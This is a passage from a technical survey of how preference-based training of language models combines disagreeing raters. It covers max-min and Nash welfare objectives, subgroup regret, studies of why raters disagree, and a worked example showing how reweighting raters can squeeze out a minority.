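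A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6 per cent of the time and the minority's only 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original one when GPT-4 judged them by each group's preferences in turn.

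| Training method | Group A (the majority in the last two rows) | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, 2 to 1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Max-min did best for group B and came within 0.3 points of the best result for group A, which suggests that much of the harm from a single reward model was avoidable. But the test used only 50 prompts, and Chakraborty and colleagues told the algorithm that there were two groups. The win rates also compare each model with the original rather than with the group's own best policy. The theorem is about regret, but the method maximizes the lowest reward, and the X/Y example shows that the policy with the highest minimum reward can have the largest regret.

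Later work has addressed some of the practical problems. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing goals makes max-min training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. According to Brodkey and colleagues, Group Robust Preference Optimization trains the policy directly, without reward models, to lower the largest training loss of any group. They point out that this leaves the other groups unprotected, since a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best outcome.

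Xiong and Singh treat max-min as one end of a family of standards. With weights $\alpha_i$ and rewards $r_i$, they maximize

$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the weighted average, and as $p$ falls to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Nash welfare is the limit as $p$ approaches zero. With equal weights and a single answer, the X/Y choice switches from Y to X at about $p = -0.79$. A developer who finds max-min too strict can choose an intermediate $p$, but has to justify that choice.

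They also let each group set a target for what it wants, and minimize the groups' combined distance from their targets. When the combination gives most weight to the largest distance, this resembles minimax regret, except that each group's distance is from a chosen target instead of from its own best policy. The method repeatedly solves ordinary weighted-average problems, with weights that depend on where the current policy falls short. The practical version needs almost no extra training once the best policy for each separate objective is available.

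### Nash welfare and the cost of learning it

Nash welfare gives larger groups more influence but still gives smaller groups some. In the ten-person example, a lottery that gives the first option probability $p$ is worth $p$ to each of the four people and $1-p$ to each of the other six. The product $p^4(1-p)^6$ is largest at $p = 0.4$, so each group gets its preferred option with probability equal to its share of the people. Max-min and minimax regret would give each option probability $1/2$, even if the split were 1 to 9. Hossain and colleagues describe Nash welfare as a middle ground between average utility and max-min, which is often considered too extreme.

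In their version of the problem, a system chooses a lottery in each round, draws an option from it and learns only what that option was worth to each person. Regret is the shortfall in the product of expected utilities. Their best algorithm raises its estimates for rarely tried options so that it keeps testing them. Its regret is of order $NK\sqrt{T}\log(NKT)$ for $N$ people, $K$ options and $T$ rounds.

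However, a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. The best possible product in the ten-person example is $0.4^4 \times 0.6^6$, or about 0.0012, so a system that gave the four people nothing would have a regret of only about 12 after 10,000 rounds. Even if the constant in the bound were 1, the bound wouldn't rule out such a system until about 240 billion rounds. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) improves on the bound and reports that, in simulations, the regret of Hossain and colleagues' algorithm still looked almost linear after 500,000 rounds.

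Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, instead use the geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product. Ignoring the four people then gives a regret of 0.51 per round, which is much more sensible. But this standard is far harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible regret grows like $T^{(N-1)/N}$. With ten people, average regret shrinks like $T^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. With 100 people, halving it takes $2^{100}$ times as many.

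Learning is slow because the geometric mean is very steep near zero. If nine people have a utility of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. If the tenth has 0.001, the mean is about 0.5. Estimating the mean therefore requires measuring very small utilities accurately. If utilities can also change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero.

Both results assume that the system receives only the chosen option's utilities. If it receives every option's utility for every person, Zhang and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ regardless of the number of people, even when the utilities change arbitrarily. This gives developers a strong reason to have raters score every candidate answer.

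*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) defines "Nash regret" using a geometric mean over rounds instead of people. This measure penalizes a system for serving the users in some rounds badly while it learns, and it is never smaller than ordinary average regret.

### Every group against its own best

Under minimax regret, some group may have to fall short of its own best outcome, because one policy serves everyone. If the system is given each person's group membership, it can answer X to group 1 and Y to group 2, and neither has any regret. This is harder when groups overlap, because a person in both groups still gets only one answer.

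In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris study this for decisions with a right answer, such as whether to lend to someone who may not repay. They argue that groups in this setting want to be treated well rather than equally. Equalizing error rates could mean deliberately making worse medical decisions for a majority because there is too little data on a minority. They call a system unfair to a group if some available rule would do significantly better on that group's members.

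Blum and Lykouris get low regret for every group at once by letting each group's preferred rule "sleep" when the person being judged isn't a member, so no group can gain much by leaving and running its own lending agency. This works when a mistake about a person counts equally for every group that person belongs to. It can fail if each group instead minimizes the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. Rejecting one good applicant raises the false-negative rate more in a group with few good applicants than in a group with many, so two groups can disagree about a member they share. Blum and Lykouris give a case in which no rule does nearly as well for both groups as each could do alone.

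Brodkey and colleagues extend the idea to preferences. Their algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries of the groups they belong to. After a user compares two answers, the algorithm updates all of that user's groups. A group's weight rises if its own lottery would have done better than the mixture. The groups' weighted advantages over the mixture always cancel out, so the weights can't all keep rising, and eventually no group has a fixed lottery that its members would much prefer to what they were given.

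They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they generated one comparison per person. One of the six overlapping groups was everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each method, they recorded the distortion of the worst-served group, measured against that group's own best lottery.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Answers rated by a language model |
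|---|---|---|
| Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning left the worst-served coffee drinkers worse off than ignoring everyone's preferences did. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several subgroups. In the other study, a language model rated six answers to one question under different personas, and two of the answers were factually wrong, so choosing at random did badly. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because some had unusual preferences, which makes adapting to groups look more useful than it might be for groups chosen arbitrarily.

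Minimizing the largest distortion isn't the same as minimizing the largest regret. In the X/Y example, it would give X with probability 3/8 instead of 1/6.

The smaller the group, the more comparisons the guarantee requires in total. With six groups and four answers, it takes about 210,000 comparisons from a group's members to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that no fixed lottery would beat the policy by more than 55 to 45 within that group. This means about 2.1 million comparisons in total if the group makes up 10 per cent of users, and about 21 million if it makes up 1 per cent. These figures are for the worst case, and far fewer comparisons can be enough in practice. The coffee study used only about 3,000 for training.

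### One comparator per person

If each group contains only one person, every rater has their own comparator, and no shared policy can match all of these comparators when raters disagree. In the ten-person example, each rater's best outcome is worth 1, but any shared lottery gives an average of at most 0.6, so average regret per person is at least 0.4 in every round. A system that answers each rater separately can bring this regret to zero.

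One person provides very little data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, split each person's reward model into a shared set of features that describe an answer and a short list of numbers for how much those features matter to that person. In their bounds, the error in the shared part shrinks with the total number of comparisons, while the error in the personal part shrinks only with the number from that person. Recruiting more raters therefore can't replace asking each user enough questions. For a new user, the system can reuse the shared features and has to learn only the short list.

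When even that takes too much data, Park and colleagues sort people into clusters and fit one model to each. Larger clusters have more data but represent their members less precisely, so the best number of clusters depends on how much people differ and how often they give feedback.

Personalization also can't settle decisions that apply to everyone. Hossain and colleagues mention a conference choosing how to review papers and a company making a decision that affects all its employees. A language model can explain the options differently to each person, but the conference still needs one review process.

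### Who gets the human labels?

Developers increasingly save money by having AI models predict what people would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide whose real preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) treats this choice as a welfare problem. Each person's utility $U_i$ is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels. A real label has no error, so collecting one raises that person's utility.

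Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, estimates the value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ as roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error of the AI label, $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ is a priority set by the developer, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\rho = 1$, the method maximizes weighted average utility. Lower values of $\rho$ favour people whose labels are poor, and if $\rho$ is low enough, the best allocation is max-min. The method repeatedly picks the most valuable question and updates that person's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure maximizes estimated welfare for a given budget.

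The main tests used simulated people with synthetic preferences in four regional datasets. The method could replace 20 per cent of the AI labels with true ones. The table shows label accuracy ($U_i$, in per cent) for the Africa dataset, with double priority for a randomly chosen tenth of people and $\rho = -5$.

| Method | Everyone | Lowest tenth | Priority tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
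| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. Across the four datasets, the method achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement from using true labels throughout. In a small test with 13 human judges, its answers had about the same average rank as those from the model trained entirely on true labels (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), though the latter model's answers came first more often.

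The gains came mostly from choosing informative questions. With equal priorities, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the lowest tenth's accuracy by at most 0.29 points, partly because the formula, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5, gives a person at 77 per cent only about 25 per cent more weight than a person at 82 per cent. A person in the priority group, by comparison, gets twice the weight of others. Combining the lower $\rho$ with that priority left the lowest tenth slightly worse off than maximizing the average did in three of the four datasets. After training, changing the welfare settings moved each measure by at most 0.13 points in the two datasets where Ding and colleagues checked.

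The worst-off people here are those whose preferences the labels describe least accurately. They aren't necessarily the people who benefit least from the model's answers. Someone with predictable but unpopular tastes could have accurate labels and still get answers they dislike when developers combine everyone's preferences into one policy.

### Who decides what counts as a group?

A group can have zero regret while many of its members do badly. If 70 per cent of a group wants X and 30 per cent wants only Y, X is the group's best single answer, so always giving X satisfies a group-level standard. *Leave No One Undermined* describes a similar case, where a treatment has zero regret over a broad group but seriously harms one of its two subgroups. Blum and Lykouris cite research showing that a system can appear fair when gender and race are considered separately and still discriminate heavily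 against Black women.

One reply is to list many overlapping groups. In Brodkey and colleagues' bound, the penalty for having more groups grows only with the logarithm of their number, so adding intersections such as older women or young experts adds little to it as long as each has enough members. Members of smaller groups may also agree more with each other, and Brodkey and colleagues prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows. The main constraint is the size of the smallest group. Clustering raters by their choices avoids having to name groups in advance, but someone still has to choose the number of clusters, and a minority too small to form its own cluster is grouped with other raters.

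A tiny group with unusual tastes could also control the outcome. Suppose group 1 in the X/Y example is only 1 per cent of users. Max-min still picks X, which leaves that 1 per cent 0.1 better off than under Y and everyone else 0.5 worse off. Minimax regret also ignores group size, but its lottery leaves the other 99 per cent only 0.083 worse off each than under Y. Nash welfare calculated over individuals would take group size into account and pick Y.

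If the utilities are measured correctly, they should already reflect any extra importance that a change of 0.1 has for people who have very little. A defence of max-min therefore has to rest on a separate principle that the worst-off come first. That principle is easier to accept when the stakes are serious, as with medical advice, than when a small group dislikes every available writing style.

Brodkey and colleagues describe a milder option, proposed by Latham and Moharrami, that maximizes average utility while guaranteeing each protected group a minimum level. In the X/Y example, a floor of 0.21 for group 1 would require choosing X one time in ten and would lower group 2's utility by 0.05. A floor above 0.3 would be impossible to meet, so developers need to estimate the best each group could achieve before setting a floor.

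## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

The choice between a comparator based on the best rater and one that counts every rater depends on why raters disagree. Guaranteeing a group a minimum level of utility makes sense if its members want something different from everyone else, but if they are wrong about whether a road is congested, acting on their answer helps nobody, including them. When raters estimate a fact, one of them is the most accurate (barring ties), even if nobody can tell which, whereas calling a rater accurate about values requires a further standard.

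*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. Many prompts involve both. Two doctors who disagree about an answer on painkillers may differ over how likely a side effect is, how much risk a patient should accept, or both.

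### What the choice of outcome settles

Hao and Duan answer this question differently in their two papers, scoring raters against customers' preferences in 2024 and against checkable facts in 2026. For traffic, those facts come from California's network of nearly 40,000 detectors in the road surface, whose data reach outside companies only after a delay. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check, so the 2026 approach doesn't apply to most of the preference data used to train language models.

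Both papers also treat a rater's preference as that rater's belief about the outcome. This is harmless for traffic, where "preferring" the answer that says the road is congested just means believing it. It is a strong assumption for customers' preferences, because a rater may like one thing and expect customers to like another.

Suppose one answer is blunt and the other is gentle, and the outcome is 1 if a randomly chosen customer prefers the blunt answer. The table gives three raters' expected squared losses in two markets.

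| Rater | Loss if 30% of customers prefer blunt | Loss if 70% do |
|---|---|---|
| Likes blunt answers and reports 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likes gentle answers and reports 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Likes blunt answers but reports the customers' true share | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The third rater scores best in both markets by ignoring their own taste. If only the first two take part, the "most accurate" rater is the one who shares the majority's taste. Moving to the other market reverses their ranking even though neither rater's knowledge has changed, which would not happen if one working traffic sensor were replaced with another.

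A developer may still want this comparator. A company that sells to these customers has good reason to value raters who predict them well. But its regret then measures how well the system forecasts demand, and whoever chose the customers has already decided whose preferences count. The 2024 simulations generated both the preferences and the outcomes at random, so they can't show whether people's own tastes are good forecasts.

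### Inferring the truth from the raters alone

Without outcomes, developers often infer the right answers from the labels. The standard method goes back to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each pair of answers has one true label, $z$, and that rater $i$ reports label $x$ with probability $\pi^{(i)}_{z,x}$. If raters err independently, the probability of all the labels on a pair is

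$$\prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{z,\,x_i}.$$

Developers can fit this model by expectation–maximization, which Hao and Duan criticise. In the simplest case, both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and rater $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever is better. Rater $i$'s vote then gets the log-odds weight $\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$, as in Abramowitz and Mattei's example of the five experts.

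The same model can be applied to a difference in taste, where seventy raters choose the blunt answer 90 per cent of the time and thirty choose the gentle one 90 per cent of the time. Starting from the majority's choices, the model labels blunt answers as truly better and estimates that the seventy are right 90 per cent of the time and the thirty 10 per cent. It gives each of the seventy a weight of 2.2 and each of the thirty a weight of −2.2, so a vote for a gentle answer from one of the thirty counts as evidence for the blunt one.

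The raters' labels support this conclusion and its opposite equally well. If we switch every true label and replace each accuracy $a_i$ with $1-a_i$, the probability of the raters' labels doesn't change. The model treats the thirty as mistaken only because there are fewer of them.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends this kind of model with information about raters' backgrounds, so that it can discard noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data with such disagreements, it recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation did. But it depends on knowing the right backgrounds. If a taste for bluntness has nothing to do with age or nationality, recording those won't reveal the two camps.

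### One ideal judge, many imperfect raters

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure regret against a single ideal judge who need not be one of the raters. In each of $K$ rounds, which they call episodes, the system produces an answer, and $M$ raters each say whether it is better than one from a fixed reference policy. The ideal judge would prefer the system's answer with probability $p_k^*$, and rater $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. Raters can depart from the judge in any pattern, within a total budget $\omega$:

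$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega \quad\text{for every rater } m.$$

Regret here is the total shortfall, compared with the best policy, in the probability that the judge prefers the system's answer to the reference answer. A bias shared by all raters counts in full toward this regret, whereas regret against the best rater can stay low because that rater has the same bias.

Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of features that describe an answer, their algorithm's regret is of order

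$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega.$$

The first term comes from random variation in the labels and shrinks as more raters judge each answer, but the second doesn't, since all the raters may lean the same way.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the larger term. Their argument for $\omega$ uses two possible answers. The judge prefers one to the reference with probability $\frac12+\Delta$ and the other with probability $\frac12$, where $\Delta = \omega/K$ (capped at ¼). All the raters choose their labels by tossing a fair coin. They depart from the judge by $\Delta$ only when the system gives the better answer, so they stay within the budget. Because their labels contain no information about which answer is better, the system gives the worse one half the time on average and loses about $\omega/2$ in total.

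With 10,000 rounds and 100 raters, the first term is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The second reaches 10 when raters differ from the judge by an average of only 0.001 per round, a tenth of a percentage point. At that point, hiring more raters helps little, since going from 100 to 10,000 would lower the sum of the two terms only from 20 to 11.

A lasting difference in values uses up far more of the budget. If the judge would choose the blunt answer 60 per cent of the time and a rater chooses it 40 per cent of the time, the deviation is 0.2. Even if only one comparison in twenty involves bluntness, $\omega$ is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after 100,000. The bound then grows in proportion to $K$, so it no longer guarantees that the system is no-regret.

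How the system combines labels also matters. The obvious method pools all the labels and fits one reward, allowing for random error but not for bias. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which this method's regret is of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of order $K$. With $\omega = 10$ and $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, that is about 1,000 instead of 20, ignoring constants. The bias enters the fitted reward and the system becomes too confident to detect it, so it keeps choosing answers that the bias makes look better.

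Their own algorithm gives less weight to rounds where predictions differ most among the reward models that still fit the data, since a biased label can do the most damage there. It weights all raters equally within a round, so it does not search for the best one.

The result is weaker when the system also has to learn how its actions change its situation, because regret then includes another term of order $\sqrt{K}$ that extra raters don't reduce. This term doesn't arise for a model writing a single answer, but it does for one holding a conversation, which has to learn how users reply. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on $\omega$ in advance. If the true value is higher, the guarantee fails, and the coin-tossing example shows that it may be impossible to detect this from the labels alone.

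Defining the ideal judge is a harder problem. Shi and colleagues' examples of imperfection include disagreements about verbosity or what counts as helpful, but these could just as well be differences in values. If the judge is meant to represent the average rater, the budget is also a poor measure of the danger. Suppose half the raters choose blunt answers 70 per cent of the time, the other half 30 per cent, and the judge 50 per cent. Every rater deviates by 0.2 in every round, so the bound is linear, but the deviations cancel and the pooled labels have no bias. Shi and colleagues leave populations with several legitimate objectives to future work.

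### What do raters disagree about?

Studies of preference data have found plenty of disagreement that doesn't look like error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets Huang and colleagues used to estimate raters' reliability. Raters preferred different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair.

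| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref also had many disagreements about refusals. Overall, factors such as complexity, verbosity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of disagreements. The last row is the closest to rater error, since one rater may have missed a mistake that another noticed, but it also includes cases where raters saw the same mistake and disagreed about how much it mattered.

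These figures probably understate carelessness. The researchers inferred causes from the text without asking the raters, and a difference in length is a plausible explanation for a disagreement even if one rater clicked at random. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences also removes many of the least reliable choices.

In medicine, missing information seems to contribute more to disagreement between raters than real medical uncertainty does. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5 per cent of cases. In a subset that other physicians had tagged for uncertainty, the disagreement rate was 28.0 per cent when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4 per cent when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2 per cent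 when there was none. Clearer and more complete prompts could therefore remove some of the disagreement, although these tags explain only about 3 per cent of its variance.

The study also split the variance in the judgements themselves. Consistent differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4 per cent, the criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. That remainder could contain stable differences in how physicians approach certain cases, or inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

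The strongest claim that disagreement reflects values comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses to invented mental health prompts on eight factors. Agreement, measured by a correlation that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. Agreement was lowest for suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews they described different clinical philosophies. One prioritized safety, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third cultural context.

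Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about norms and that better measurement wouldn't resolve it. The consistent differences are good evidence against carelessness, at least for these three psychiatrists, but they don't rule out factual error. Whether a directive answer keeps a suicidal person safer than a conversational one is partly an empirical question. Jafari and colleagues also note that the consequences unfold over months or years and the rater never sees them. One of the psychiatrists could therefore be right without anyone being able to tell which.

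### Do raters agree with themselves?

Asking the same rater again can separate inconsistency from stable disagreement. Suppose rater $i$ picks the first answer with probability $p_i$ each time, independently, and let $\bar p$ be the average over raters. Two randomly chosen raters disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One randomly chosen rater, asked twice, gives different answers with probability

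$$2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

The gap between the two rates is therefore twice the variance of $p_i$, which measures lasting differences between raters. If every rater answers by tossing a coin, both rates are 50 per cent. If half the raters always pick the first answer and half always pick the second, two raters disagree 50 per cent of the time, but no rater ever changes their answer. A dataset with one label per rater looks the same in both cases.

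*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a test, in which ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. In the remaining cases, some may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. Even so, if two different raters disagreed on 40 per cent of pairs like those in the first group, a rater's own inconsistency (26 per cent) would account for roughly two thirds of the disagreement. Ten raters are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that some split votes reflect inconsistency rather than a clash of values.

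*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar items in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. It counts a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this measure, 19.9 per cent of 683 comparisons were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and 35.7 per cent of 673 were inconsistent in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

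The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57 per cent of them, and in 32 per cent had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. These percentages apply only to ratings chosen for being inconsistent, not to ratings in general.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could remove a more permissive set of values along with the noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have much less room to be inconsistent than raters with more moderate views.

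Other evidence suggests that many preferences are weak. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of model answers, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen answer in 200 trials. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and some justified an answer they had rejected. Interviews are therefore weaker evidence of values, since people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. The result doesn't prove that these participants had no preference, however, because others gave reasons that matched their original choice.

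*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how raters read. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, and those who moved back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often. Careless reading and indecision could each explain part of this pattern, but so could harder prompts.

Together, these studies suggest that differing values, ambiguity and carelessness are all common causes of disagreement, that the share due to each varies with the task, and that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones. None of the studies gives a general estimate of those shares.

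### Telling the causes apart

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But systematic variation doesn't always reflect different values. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently disagree with one who takes it to mean "comforting", even if they want the same things from a model. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect this difference in interpretation. A developer needs several tests, and the table shows what each would typically find.

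| Cause of disagreement | Ask the same rater again | Add context or define the criterion | Show evidence about the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or no real preference | Answers change | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ambiguous prompt | Answers may change | Disagreement falls | Little effect |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Answers stay the same | Disagreement falls | Little effect |
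| Mistaken factual belief | Answers stay the same | Little effect | Disagreement falls |
| Difference in values | Answers stay the same | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains |

Comparing groups of raters is another check. If members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders on many related prompts, their disagreement with outsiders is unlikely to be random error. It could still come from false beliefs the group shares rather than from its values. A lack of group differences doesn't show that disagreement is error either, because people in the same group can want different things.

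Showing raters evidence is the hardest of these tests, because the evidence may not exist yet for questions like the psychiatrists'. Asking raters the same question again is much easier. About 385 repeated comparisons, or about four for each of 100 raters, are enough to estimate how often raters contradict themselves to within 5 percentage points, if the repeats are roughly independent. MultiPref has four labels on each of about 10,000 pairs, so these repeats would have added about 1 per cent more labels.

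## What low regret against one rater does to a divided population

Suppose a developer has run those tests and found a lasting difference in taste, but still uses a system built to match its best rater. The developer scores raters against customers' choices, as in Hao and Duan's 2024 scheme. A small example, which is in neither of their papers, shows what happens to the minority. Its figures come from applying their update.

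### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 60 always prefer answer A and report 1, and 40 always prefer answer B and report 0. Each round compares A and B once. The outcome is the choice of a randomly drawn member of the same population, so it is A 60 per cent of the time.

A rater who prefers A loses 0.40 per round on average, and one who prefers B loses 0.60, so the 60 who prefer A tie for best. The equal average is always 0.60, which matches the population's split. Its loss is 0.16 when the outcome is A and 0.36 when it is B, or 0.24 on average. Because the raters' reports are so spread out, the equal average has a regret of −0.16 per round against the best rater.

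Now let the system reweight the raters for 100 rounds. With Hao and Duan's step size, $\alpha$ is about 0.202, so a rater keeps 79.8 per cent of their weight after a wrong report and all of it after a right one. If exactly 60 outcomes favour A, the raters who prefer A are wrong 40 times and the others are wrong 60 times. The weight of a rater who prefers B, as a fraction of the weight of one who prefers A, is then

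$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^{60}}{(1-\alpha)^{40}} = (1-\alpha)^{20} \approx 0.011.$$

The 40 raters start with 40 per cent of the weight and end with about 0.7 per cent. The aggregate label, the weighted average of the reports, rises from 0.60 to about 0.99.

Chance affects the result only slightly. With 55 outcomes for A the label would end at about 0.93, and with 65 it would end above 0.99. Longer runs make the result more extreme, because the minority's extra mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ while the step size shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$. After 1,000 rounds, the 40 raters would have about a millionth of the weight. Even a majority of 51 to 49 would end with 98 per cent of the weight after 10,000 rounds if 5,100 outcomes went its way.

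### What the guarantee allows

If the outcomes for A and B are spread evenly through the 100 rounds, the system's total loss is about 34. The best rater's is 40, so regret is about −6, which is better than the guarantee requires. But the system would have lost only 24 if it had kept the equal average it started from.

A fixed label $p$ has an expected loss per round of

$$0.24 + (p-0.6)^2.$$

This is no more than the best rater's 0.40 for any $p$ between 0.2 and 1. A system could therefore be no-regret with a label of 0.6, which matches the population, or 1, which leaves the minority out, or even 0.2, which favours B by four to one although most people prefer A. The guarantee doesn't require a label of 1. The multiplicative update moves the label there because, as in the ten-rater example, it gives no credit for improving the average.

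Measuring regret against a stronger comparator, the best fixed weighting of the same raters, rules this out. That weighting loses 0.24 per round in the long run, so a system with no regret against it must keep its label close to 0.6 in nearly every round. The exponentiated gradient algorithm would keep about 40 per cent of the weight on the minority. A developer could make this change without collecting new data.

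A wins the majority vote, and if everyone's preference is equally strong, always answering A gives an average utility of 0.60, whereas answering A 60 per cent of the time gives 0.52. But the update, like a majority vote, would still favour A if the 60 gained only 0.1 from A and the 40 gained 1 from B, even though B would then give the higher average utility. The 0.99 label is also misleading in later stages of training, because it implies that hardly anyone disagrees.

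### From the label to the model

Suppose the developer uses the label $p$ as a soft target in direct preference optimization. Let $h$ be the amount by which training raises the model's log-odds of A over B, compared with the reference model. The loss is

$$-p\ln\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-\beta h),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It is smallest when $\beta h = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Reweighting raises the right side from about 0.4 to 4.9. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, a fully trained model would give A 60 per cent of the time with the equal average and more than 99 per cent with the reweighted label.

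With a weaker drift penalty, even the equal average can produce a model that almost never gives the minority's answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, a label of 0.60 raises the log-odds by 4.1, and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time. Hao and Duan set $\beta$ even lower, to 0.01, in their GPT-2 test. A developer who wants the model to keep giving the minority's answer therefore has to consider the drift penalty as well as the raters' weights. Halpern and colleagues call the broader problem preference collapse, in which optimization concentrates a model on a few high-reward answers and amplifies majority views.

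Keeping every rater's label in the data may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that divided raters and pairs on which they largely agreed, even when the models trained on all the labels instead of a majority verdict.

### Is the best rater a dictator?

When the benchmark is one person's judgement, it is natural to think of the dictator in Arrow's theorem. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow started from the fact that majority votes can form a cycle and asked whether another way of combining individual tastes would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that he considered:

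- The method must work for any coherent set of individual preferences.
- It must respect unanimous preferences.
- Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- It must have no dictator.

No method that produces a coherent group ranking satisfies all four, except in the simplest cases. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) defines a dictator as a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

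The comparator's total loss is one person's loss, so a system that copied this person in every round would have zero regret while ignoring the other 99. A developer who regards zero regret as complete success therefore accepts one person's judgement as good enough for everybody.

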